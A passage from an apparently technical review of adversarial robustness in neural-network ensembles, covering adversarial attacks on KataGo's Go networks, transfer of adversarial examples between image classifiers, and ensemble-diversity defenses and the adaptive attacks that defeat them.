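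The test also used a fixed attack. Tseng and colleagues report that the positions came from the original attack on KataGo, and that the networks learned from games by humans and convolutional programs instead of from self-play. An adversary trained against the hybrid might do much better than 23.91%. The pure transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the attack made for KataGo, but it lost far more often after the attacker was trained against it.

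### Teaching KataGo about rings

If the problem is that ring positions are rare in training, the obvious remedy is to add more of them. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. At first the share was 0.08%, and the positions were written by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players reported other rings that KataGo misjudged.

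The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that KataGo's network from May 2023 won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without any search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against this network, the adversary won 47% of games even when the network searched with 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring adversary that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It could also beat every earlier network of the same design. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attack to the training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%. Tseng and colleagues responded with another adversary, which builds larger, elongated rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This adversary's extra training took 293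 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with an estimated 41,511 days for the network it beat.

The attack on the May 2024 network also works on its predecessor, the December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games against the older network, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained against it. Two successive KataGo checkpoints would therefore be a poor pair of ensemble members. The newer one can correct the older one on rings that its training has covered, but an attacker who starts from the newer one may well beat both.

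### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developers reacted to attacks as people found them, while Tseng and colleagues did so systematically. They called the original June 2022 network v0 and the adversary that beat it a0. In each of nine rounds, they first retrained the network, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary against the improved network. This produced the networks v1 to v9 and the adversaries a1 to a9.

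Each new network quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept its defense against older adversaries, because games from all earlier rounds stayed in its training data. Retraining the network took only 282 processor-days over all nine rounds, compared with 5,114 for training the adversaries. In ordinary play at 4,096 visits, v9 was only about 107 rating points below v0 and still far stronger than any human.

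The final adversary, a9, still beat v9 in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and in 42% at 65,536. It also attacked all the earlier networks successfully, even when they used 4,096 visits. Every adversary in the series used a ring, but the size and position of the ring varied, as did the shape of the small group inside it. a9 used a compact diamond. For a human, knowing how to stop one of these attacks is almost enough to stop them all, but the networks didn't generalize in this way.

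A program could use v0 to v9 as an ensemble of ten, and disagreement among them could expose an older attack such as a7's. That adversary trained against v7 and, like the others, can also beat the earlier networks, while v8 and v9 have learned to defend. Suppose that on some position from this attack the first eight networks wrongly output +0.9 and the last two correctly output −0.9. The average is +0.54, so a program that relied on it would fall for an attack that v9 alone would avoid. The disagreement would still give a clear warning, because the standard deviation is 0.72 and a lower confidence bound two standard deviations below the mean would be −0.90.

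On a position from a9's attack, all ten networks might output +0.9. The average would then be +0.9 and the spread zero, so neither method would help. This example is hypothetical because Tseng and colleagues report who won the games, not what all ten networks would output for the same board. Still, the series of networks suggests that disagreement among members trained against different attacks can reveal an attack that some of them have seen, but that an attacker who keeps going until the last member loses may find a position that the others misjudge too.

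The experiment doesn't test an ensemble, however, because the adversary played one network at a time and never had to find a single line of play that fooled all ten at once. The networks are also very closely related, since each one started from the parameters of the one before and trained on much of the same data. Ten networks trained separately, each against its own adversaries, might share fewer mistakes. The predecessors of a9 had also trained against the older networks one after another, so those networks weren't entirely new opponents for it.

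To test v9 against an adversary that had no contact with v1 to v8, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, which did not yet use rings, and trained it against v9 alone. It still learned a ring attack, and it won 81% of games when v9 used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A third adversary, which started from the finished original adversary, won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. The nine rounds had therefore made v9 harder to beat at high search, at least for these adversaries. But v9 still had the same general weakness, and new adversaries could find it again.

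### Attacks that cross from one training line to another

The nine rounds and KataGo's official training are separate attempts to fix the same vulnerability in the same network family. The two lines of training began to diverge after June 2022, and the official December 2023 network also has a different convolutional design. Results from attacks trained against one such line and tested on another are more relevant to ensemble design.

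| Attack and the network it trained against | Win rate there (visits by the network) | Other network, no further training | Win rate there (visits by the network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring attack on KataGo, June 2022 | 97% (4,096) | Transformer | 2.5% (512) |
| Ring attack on KataGo, December 2023 | 65% (4,096) | v9 | 5% |
| Ring attack on KataGo, May 2024 | 56% (65,536) | KataGo, December 2023 | 35% (65,536) |
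| a9's ring attack on v9 | 59% (4,096) | KataGo, December 2023 | 36% (4,096) |
| Outsider's ring attack on v9 | 81% (512) | KataGo, December 2023 | 4% (256) |
| Gift attack on KataGo, December 2023 | 91% (512) | KataGo, June 2022, and the transformer | 0% (4) |

At 256 visits, the attack by a9 won 66% of games against the December 2023 network, which it had never played before. In the other direction, the ring attack made for the December 2023 network won only 5% against v9. Transfer depends on which of the many possible rings an adversary uses, and an attacker can choose the ring, so no single transfer rate describes how similar two networks are.

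The low figures in the table are therefore weak reassurance. A designer who tested v9 and the December 2023 network only with the outsider's attack would have thought them complementary, but they look much less so when tested with a9.

### The gift attack

The last row of the table covers an attack that does not use a ring. To encourage a new strategy, Tseng and colleagues took a version of an adversary that did not yet use rings and trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network. The adversary learned to exploit the superko rule, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position.

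*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary, shows the trick in a board position. KataGo plays an unnecessary stone that leaves two of its stones open to capture, and the adversary takes them with a single stone. KataGo predicts that it can capture that stone in return, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary then has time to secure a key point and revive a group of apparently dead stones. KataGo's inputs do mark the moves that superko forbids, and giving up the two stones would have gained it nothing even without the rule.

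The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, where this network is already superhuman, but its success rate dropped sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. After the developers added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the attack lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. It never won a game against the June 2022 network or the transformer, even when those networks used only four visits per move.

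David Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift attack, although the attack's wins alone suggest a flaw confined to one line of training, which an ensemble should catch. The older networks apparently share at least part of the wrong evaluation and escape the attack because the adversary can't lead them into the positions they misjudge. An ensemble lacks that protection because its members also have to evaluate positions they would never have reached by themselves.

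Wu gives a likely reason in the comments on *Beyond the Board*. The exact form of the superko rule almost never matters, and the shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless. Wu found that the raw network's predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule does. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe without learning the exception. This kind of mistake involves only two or three moves, so search corrects it much more easily than a mistake about a ring.

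### Why the networks keep missing rings

Convolution is no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against equally strong opponents that choose moves the same way has little incentive to explore unusual strategies. It can learn a flawed way of judging groups that its opponents never exploit. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

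Eyes are the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Wu later explained to Go Magic that a common rule of thumb treats an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule usually works, but it fails for a group that loops back on itself, where two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Human players also misjudge such groups, but they generally understand the exception once someone explains it.

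The other difficulty is the number of cases. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists ways ring fights differ, such as the size of the ring, the kind of eye it has, the state of the group inside and the number of liberties each group has. Combinations of these multiply quickly. The same is true of ordinary fights between groups, but self-play produces plenty of those, and what a network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Any one adversary finds one or two gaps, more or less by chance, and then stops searching for others.

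Scarcity of examples can't be the only problem, or v9 would have been much safer after nine rounds in which nearly a fifth of its games were against ring specialists. It generalized too little from one kind of ring to the next. This offers some hope for an ensemble, because if the gaps left after such training are scattered over a huge number of cases, members trained on different sets of rings might have different gaps, and their disagreement would then be informative. However, a9's success against the December 2023 network is a reason not to assume that the gaps will differ without deliberate effort.

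Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of players, which might produce games with rings without anyone having to identify them first. This would change the source of the games, which a new seed or architecture does not do.

### KataGo's newer networks

In July 2026, KataGo's news page announced the first official release to support transformers, and the main training run received its first transformer networks in late August. The run's highest-rated network, kata1-tf3-b11c768, is a transformer. The announcements don't mention rings, and nobody appears to have published a test of these transformers or KataGo's 2025 networks against an adversary trained to beat them.

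Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the issue is "still unsolved" because some configuration will always be large or unusual enough to fool the network. The interview doesn't name a particular network.

A designer can now combine strong KataGo networks with quite different architectures, but those networks may have trained on many of the same games. For example, one of the strong convolutional networks released in March 2026 was trained with a new optimizer, but mostly on KataGo's public game data. Tseng and colleagues' transformer acquired the ring weakness from games alone, so shared training games are a good reason to test ensemble members on rings before counting their agreement as evidence.

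## Adversarial examples that pass between image classifiers

Image classifiers are much easier to attack than Go programs, and most of what researchers know about transfer comes from studying them. An attacker can change an image directly, whereas a Go position has to arise from legal moves. Training dozens of classifiers and testing attacks between every pair is also practical. Researchers have used such experiments to explain why attacks transfer and to train ensembles whose members resist attacks designed for the other members. Most of these ensemble defenses date from 2019 to 2021 and are now outdated, but the reason they fell short also applies to averaged value networks.

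A classifier gives each possible class a probability. Its loss on an image is low when the correct class gets a high probability, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that raise the loss and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance ε of its original value. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, about 0.03, and people hardly notice changes this small. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's parameters. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes on a substitute network and then tries them on the target.

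### Changing the seed, optimizer or architecture

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured how often an attack on one classifier also fools another. For each of three convolutional designs, they trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They did this with two common optimizers (training algorithms), SGD and Adam. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks, with a limit of 8/255, that also fooled a second network of the same design.

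| Design | Both trained with SGD | Both trained with Adam | Attack made on SGD network, tried on Adam network | Attack made on Adam network, tried on SGD network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 90% | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| VGG11 | 59% | 52% | 78% | 64% |
| VGG11 with batch normalization | 83% | 49% | 62% | 50% |

Training a ResNet18 from a different random seed gives it very little protection against adversarial examples made for another ResNet18. Figures from Jordan's 60,000 networks imply that a second network fails on about 62% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the first gets wrong. For attacks transferred between ResNet18s, the share is 90% or more.

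Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that the optimizer is critical and suggest mixing SGD and Adam networks in an ensemble. Their PGD results give this advice little support. For ResNet18, transfer rates between networks trained with different optimizers fall between the rates for the two same-optimizer pairs, and for VGG11, mixing optimizers makes transfer more common. Architecture matters more, and attacks made on VGG networks fool ResNets more often than the reverse. Reducing each color channel of the input to one or two bits made networks much harder to fool with attacks made on other models.

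Transfer also depends heavily on the kind of attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification, and it can be set to require a more confident mistake. Between ResNet18s trained with SGD, only 4% of its minimal changes transferred. At a high confidence setting, the changes were five to six times as large and 83% of them transferred. Two networks can therefore look independent under an attack that barely causes a mistake, but much less so under one that causes a confident mistake.

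### The linear case

A small calculation explains much of this. Let g1 and g2 be the gradients of two models' losses at the same image, and let θ be the angle between them. If the attacker changes the image by a small vector δ, model 2's loss rises by approximately the inner product g2·δ. A step of length e along model 1's gradient is δ = e·g1/‖g1‖, so

rise in model 2's loss = e‖g2‖cos θ

The step raises model 1's loss by e‖g1‖. If the gradients point the same way and have equal length, the attack works equally well on both models. If they are at right angles, the attack has no effect on model 2, and if the angle is obtuse, it makes model 2 more accurate.

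Suppose that both gradients have the same length and both models fail after the same rise in loss. A step R times as long as the shortest one that fools model 1 will also fool model 2 if R·cos θ is at least 1, where θ is the angle between the gradients. With R = 3, this holds for any angle up to about 71 degrees. An attack that takes the minimal step (R = 1) transfers only if the gradients coincide.

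Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, state that independently trained networks are likely to have roughly orthogonal gradients. This can be compatible with transfer rates above 90%, because in a space with many dimensions, roughly orthogonal gradients can still be much more aligned than random directions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.1 is five times that, though it corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, and an attacker with ten times the minimal step could exploit it. PGD also recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved route that this linear calculation ignores.

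An attacker who knows all the members of an ensemble doesn't need transfer at all. Suppose K members have orthogonal gradients of equal length ‖g‖, with unit vectors u1 to uK along them. By Pythagoras, the sum of these unit vectors has length √K. A step of length e along the sum raises every member's loss by

e‖g‖/√K

The attacker needs a step twice as long against four members as against one, and ten times as long against a hundred. So a joint attack on all the members is only moderately harder, even if attacking one has no effect on the others.

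If every pair of gradients has cosine c, the squared length of the sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and the same step raises each member's loss by

e‖g‖ · √(c + (1 − c)/K)

The expression under the root is the earlier formula for the variance of an ensemble's average error, with c in place of the error correlation r. For ten members with c = 0.6, the root is √0.64 = 0.8, so the attacker needs a step only 1.25 times as long as for a single network.

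The joint step also moves every member by the same amount. If the members are value networks and the gradients are those of their outputs, the step raises the mean and leaves the spread between members unchanged, so a lower confidence bound rises exactly as much as the mean. In this symmetrical case, the most efficient attack on the average can't be detected from disagreement between members, even if the attacker makes no effort to hide it.

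The expression becomes zero only if c falls to −1/(K − 1), at which point no small step raises all the losses at once. Two gradients then point in opposite directions, and three lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. As Adam and Speciel point out, the required arrangement gets closer to orthogonal as the ensemble grows, and independently trained networks are supposedly close to orthogonal already. With ten members, the whole benefit of training for misaligned gradients comes from lowering the cosine from 0 to −0.11.

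Adam and Speciel rate an ensemble by the fraction of all directions that lower every member's confidence in the correct class. For K orthogonal gradients the fraction is 1/2^K, or 1 in 1,024 for ten members, so random noise will rarely hurt all the members together. But an attacker can compute the best direction, and then needs a step only √10, or about 3.2, times as long as for a single member.

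### Boundaries that lie close together

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its prediction changes from one class to another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far apart two models' boundaries are, using MNIST (a collection of small images of handwritten digits) and a dataset of Android malware.

The source network's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 from an MNIST image in an adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 further or nearer. The attacks used steps of length 5, which went far past both boundaries and would change each of the 784 pixels by about 0.18 if spread evenly. The gap between the boundaries grew only to 0.63 when the second network had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For most pairs of models,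 the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions that led to a real image of another digit, so the attack did not create the similarity.

The same researchers counted how many different directions an attacker can use. If the attacker can take a step R times the minimum needed, the linear approximation allows about R² mutually orthogonal directions that work, by the same Pythagorean argument as in the joint attack. Between two fully connected networks, they found on average 44 such directions that fooled the source, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Between convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the source and only about 2 of those transferred. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports a related pattern within single networks. The distance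 to the boundary increases with each dimension added to the subspace under study, but less than proportionally, and most of the increase comes in the first few dimensions.

An ensemble is hard to attack jointly only if the members' adversarial regions overlap little. Tramèr and colleagues built an example where attacks on separate models do not transfer at all. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks initially transferred between the two. They then altered two pixels in the center of each image, giving them the same sign if the image showed a 7 and opposite signs if it showed a 3. A quadratic model can predict the label perfectly from this pattern, but a linear model can't use it. After training on the new images, ordinary attacks still fooled the linear model and flipping the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither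 attack affected the other model.

This is close to an ideal pair of ensemble members because they rely on different evidence. An attacker can still easily fool both by making both changes to the same image.

### Predictive but fragile features

The training data can explain why different models have decision boundaries that lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s, then shifted each image of one digit toward the average of the other. They computed this shift without using a network, yet it lowered a linear model's accuracy from 98% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99% to 43% and a convolutional network's from nearly 100% to 76%. Any model that learns this task well will probably use the difference between the two averages, so it will be somewhat vulnerable to shifts in that direction.

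Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed this idea into a general account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For a task with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function that maps an image x to a number. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse what it indicates with a small change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such features.

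The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tests whether adversarial changes contain real information about the classes. The researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose another class for it, altered it slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. The resulting dataset looks mislabeled to a person, with pictures of dogs labeled as cats. The researchers then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labeled ones. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network got 63.3% right. When they had given every image of one class the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently matched the wrong label, it still got 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%.

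So the tiny changes that had fooled the first network carried information that a different network could learn and use. This suggests that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, and changing such a feature fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues supported this explanation by training five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but they also cite a separate result by Preetum Nakkiran that supports the same explanation. Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

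Adversarial weaknesses thus seem to include at least two kinds, those specific to one trained network and those that come from the data. As with the ordinary errors discussed earlier, training with new random seeds changes the first kind but leaves the second largely in place.

Using different training objectives may reduce transfer more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the non-robust features that help an ordinary classifier are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is a reason to combine members trained with different objectives, but the individual members would still not be safe, since networks trained by these other methods were also largely vulnerable, even when Li and colleagues trained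 them on robust features.

### Training members to resist each other's attacks

If similar networks share weaknesses, a natural response is to train an ensemble's members together and penalize similarity between them. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 measured similarity in the members' outputs, gradients and internal features.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, worked on the outputs. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), leaves all members free to agree on the correct class and makes them disagree about which wrong class comes next. For each training image, it removes the correct class from each member's list of probabilities and scales what is left to a vector of length 1. The determinant of the matrix of inner products between these vectors equals the squared volume they span. It is 1 if the vectors are orthogonal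 and 0 if two members spread their remaining probability over the wrong classes in the same proportions. During training, the method rewards

α · (entropy of the averaged prediction) + β · log(determinant)

The entropy term keeps the ensemble from putting all its probability on one class. Without it, the best solution gives every wrong class a probability of zero, so the members can't differ in how they distribute probability among the wrong classes. With ten classes and three members, the ideal result assigns each member a different three of the nine wrong classes.

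Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. On CIFAR-10, ADP made the individual members slightly worse but lowered the ensemble's error rate to 6.56%, from 6.78% with ordinary training. Under a white-box PGD attack, it raised the ensemble's accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01 and from 6.6% to 30.4% at ε = 0.02. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, accuracy at ε = 0.01 rose only from 11.7% to 18.3%. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* later suggested that this gain was smaller because ADP leads each member to specialize in a subset of the classes, which works badly when there are many.

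The entropy term alone, without the determinant, produced about four fifths of the improvement on CIFAR-10, with accuracy of 43.2% at ε = 0.01 and 26.8% at ε = 0.02. Pang and colleagues note that the entropy term also increases diversity indirectly. But they also show that it acts much like label smoothing, a standard technique that discourages overconfident predictions, so the results do not clearly show that diversity caused the improvement.

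Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a penalty to the training loss that approximates the largest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients. They tested five-member ensembles on MNIST with ε of 0.1 and 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 with ε of 0.03 and 0.09. All their attacks were black-box transfer attacks, computed on a separate ensemble of five.

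For ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty raised accuracy under the most successful attack from 8.6% to 50.0% at ε = 0.03, but only from 3.2% to 11.7% at ε = 0.09, as one would expect if a longer step makes up for a larger angle. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. Training the ensemble on adversarial examples from another network instead gave 65.9% at ε = 0.03, and combining the two methods gave 71.3%.

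*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains each member of an ensemble on images altered to fool the other members. For example, it slightly changes a photo of a ship until one member's hidden layer responds as it would to a photo of a dog, though the picture still looks like a ship. It then trains all the other members to classify the picture as a ship, so they learn not to rely on whatever fooled the first. DVERGE repeats this for every member throughout training.

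Yang and colleagues also measured transfer within all three kinds of ensemble, each with three ResNet-20 members, on CIFAR-10 with attacks of ε = 0.03. Pang and colleagues had reported that ADP greatly reduced transfer between members, but in this test 60% to 70% of attacks on one ADP member still fooled another. With the gradient penalty, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the three members. With DVERGE, the rate was between 3% and 6%.

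That is a large drop from the rates of 90% or more between ResNet18s that differ only in seed, and it shows that training can change error correlation under attack. Yet Yang and colleagues describe DVERGE's accuracy under white-box attacks as still "quite low". The linear calculation suggests a reason. Even if three members had orthogonal gradients, and so no transfer between them, an attacker who knew all three would need a step only 1.7 times as long as for one. Compared with adversarial training alone, combining it with DVERGE improved accuracy on ordinary images and under transfer attacks but made the ensemble weaker against large white-box attacks. The networks had limited capacity, so learning varied fragile features left less of it for robust ones.

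*TRS*, a method from 2021, added the condition that models be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the image changes. Its theory bounds transfer between two models by their smoothness and the similarity of their gradients. Gradients that are misaligned at the original image give little protection if they align a short distance away, so TRS trains models to be smooth as well as to have dissimilar gradients.

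### Attacks on the whole ensemble

An ensemble defense has to withstand an attacker who knows about the ensemble. Warren He and colleagues made this point in 2017 in *Adversarial Example Defense: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, which studied three defenses that combined several weaker ones. Adaptive attacks beat all three with small changes to the images. The more optimistic *ATHENA* (2020) reports experiments with ensembles of 2 to 14 members drawn from a library of 22 weak defenses, and concludes that a robust ensemble needs a diverse set. Both findings can be right, since diversity may be necessary but not sufficient.

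In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen published defenses, including ADP. These defenses had generally been tested with adaptive attacks, but incompletely. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and each defense needed an attack tuned to it. Surviving a standard attack is therefore little evidence of how a defense will perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

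The usual attack on an ensemble averages its members' gradients. If one member's gradient is much larger than the rest, the attack mostly targets that member, a problem Ravikumar and colleagues call gradient domination. They proposed averaging only the signs of the gradients, which gives each member equal weight at every pixel. This multiplied the attack's success rate by up to 1.56 without extra computation. An ensemble could therefore look robust only because the test attack concentrated on one member.

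Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, defended ADP against part of the criticism. Tramèr and colleagues had used an attack that starts from an image the ensemble already misclassifies and then moves along the decision boundary. Bui and colleagues objected that the starting images had changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, while ADP's adversarially trained version had been trained only on changes between 0.01 and 0.05. But the size of the starting change shouldn't matter if the attack ends with changes within the intended limit.

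ADP does not do very well in their own measurements either. They trained every model in the next table on adversarial examples and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks.

| Model (ResNet) | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 41.4% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary ensemble of three | 43.8% | 18.4% |
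| ADP ensemble of three | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Bui and colleagues' ensemble of three | 48.6% | 20.8% |

ADP appears to improve on an ordinary ensemble under PGD, but the advantage disappears under the stronger attack. With only 1,000 test images, though, a difference of about a point could be chance. The new method keeps a small lead, but all the ensembles lose most of their apparent robustness, and an ensemble of three networks does only slightly better than a single network.

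Bui and colleagues' method takes an image altered to attack one member of the ensemble and trains that member to classify it correctly. If a second member also classifies the image correctly, training reinforces that answer. If the second member gets it wrong, training pushes its output toward equal probabilities for all classes, so that it at least won't outvote the first.

They compared this method with ADP in ensembles of two, and the result is the clearest evidence that low transfer is not enough. A member of the ADP ensemble was right on about 32% of images when attacked directly and about 62% when the attack targeted the other member. For their own ensemble, the figures were about 42% and 58%. Attacks therefore transferred less between the ADP members, relative to how well they worked on their original target. But the ADP ensemble as a whole was right on 42.9% of images under attack,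 compared with 45.5% for their ensemble. Both members were wrong on 49.5% of images in each ensemble, but both were right on 25.7% in the ADP ensemble and 39.9% in theirs. The ADP ensemble therefore depended more often on a correct member outweighing an incorrect one, which doesn't always happen.

This leads Bui and colleagues to suggest that an ensemble can't withstand white-box attacks unless its members can withstand direct ones. That isn't strictly true, because an ensemble of two weak members would withstand small steps if their gradients exactly cancelled. But the claim holds up well for the ensembles that people have managed to train.

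Ensembles trained with ADP or the promoting-and-demoting method can also detect attacks through disagreement or uncertainty. Bui and colleagues trained a variant whose members become uncertain on each other's adversarial examples, and it separated altered from unaltered images very well, even when the changes were as small as 1/255. Those attacks were designed only to cause a wrong answer. An adaptive attacker would also aim for confident agreement, and the joint step in the linear case shows that this needn't make the attack much harder.

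A 2024 defense called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* combined predictions from several layers of one network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. It appeared very robust in its first tests. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated it the same year in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions had mainly made the gradients less useful to standard attacks. Adaptive attacks removed most of the reported robustness.

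### From pixels to game positions

Attacks on images carry over most directly to programs that play from images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) sharply lowered scores in Atari games by slightly changing the pixels before they reached the policy, the network that chooses the next action. Changes computed on one policy also harmed policies trained from another seed or even with a different learning algorithm, so learning from play instead of labeled images evidently doesn't prevent transfer. The attack generally weakened as the attacker knew less about the target.

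In those experiments, the attacker changed what the policy observed but not the game itself. A Go or chess opponent can't do this. They can't place a fraction of a stone, add up half-sized changes that each fool a different ensemble member, or move slightly further in the same direction to compensate for a larger angle. So the √K result doesn't apply directly to board positions.

An ensemble might even resist discrete changes better than continuous ones. An attacker who may add two stones to a Go position, as in the experiments by Lan and colleagues, has 19,900 choices if 200 points are empty. If 1% of these choices fool any one network, and the networks fail independently, then 199 choices fool a given network, about two fool a given pair, and there is only about a 2% chance that any choice fools all three members of an ensemble. Each added network divides the expected number of successful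 choices by 100, whereas in the linear image model, fooling three networks requires a step only 1.7 times as long as fooling one.

Two things weaken this protection. Real networks don't fail independently, as the doomed rings in Go show. An opponent who plays a whole game also chooses among far more than 19,900 positions, so they may be able to find even a very rare joint failure.

The idea of predictive but fragile features does not depend on small changes, and it fits David Wu's explanation of the rings well. A way of counting liberties that fails on rings still helps a network evaluate ordinary positions. Separately trained networks would then share the mistake because they all learned this useful method from similar games.

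The defenses are harder to apply to value networks. ADP diversifies the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes, but a value network that outputs one number has no wrong classes. If it outputs probabilities for win, draw and loss, there are only two wrong results, so at most two members can have orthogonal vectors of wrong-result probabilities. A gradient penalty would control how the members respond to fractional stones, which never appear on a board.

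DVERGE's central step, training each member on inputs that fool the others, could work with legal positions if their labels were correct. One extra stone can change who is winning, so a new position can't simply keep the original's label, as a slightly altered image of a ship can. A deep search or another reliable method would have to evaluate every new training position. For rings, an ordinary Go program's search is not always reliable enough, since KataGo missed the saving move in some of them even with a billion visits.

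## Disagreement between ensemble members on unfamiliar images

Members of an ensemble disagree more, on average, on unfamiliar images, but their disagreement tends to stay low on images that each member classifies confidently, including those they get wrong. Researchers can test this directly on image classifiers by distorting or recombining pictures and counting the errors. Disagreement should be a better warning on such images than under attack. An attacker who knows every member can search for inputs on which they all make the same mistake, whereas nothing obviously pushes the members towards one wrong answer on a blurred photograph.

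### The evidence in favor

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) established deep ensembles as the standard method for estimating a network's uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, then showed them letters. Since the networks could only answer with a digit, they should have spread their probability widely over the ten digits, giving a prediction with high entropy. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose as the ensemble grew. It rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less compute and runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

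The one exception was the letter I, on which the members agreed most. The letter is outside the training data, but it looks like a 1, so it is reasonable for every member to treat it as familiar.

Another experiment is closer to training a value network, which learns by reducing squared error. It compared two ways of estimating uncertainty in networks fitted to 20 noisy points on a curve. The spread between five networks trained on squared error was a worse guide than a variance that a network learned to predict, and combining the learned variance with an ensemble worked best far from the data.

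Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90%, the gap for those answers is 20 percentage points. They applied 80 distortions, such as blur at five strengths, to the CIFAR-10 test images. The median gap was 12.7 points for a single network and 3.7 for an ensemble of ten. On the worst quarter of the distortions, it was at least 28.8 points for the single network and 11.0 for the ensemble. The medians were similar on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, at 10.2 and 3.2. Networks with twice as many filters showed no such improvement under medium or strong distortion. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit.

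These are substantial gains, but every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the distortion increased. In a test on bacterial DNA, Ovadia and colleagues mixed familiar classes of bacteria with classes the networks had never seen. Deep ensembles did best, but even they were right on fewer than 65% of the sequences they classified with at least 90% confidence.

### Disagreement at equal confidence

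An averaged prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The members may each be unsure, or they may be sure of different things. Abe and colleagues separated the two. For a prediction that gives class i the probability pᵢ, they define

U = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

This is 0 if one class has all the probability and increases as the probability spreads out. For each class, the variance of the members' probabilities is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Adding this up over the classes gives

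U of the averaged prediction = variance between members + average U of the members

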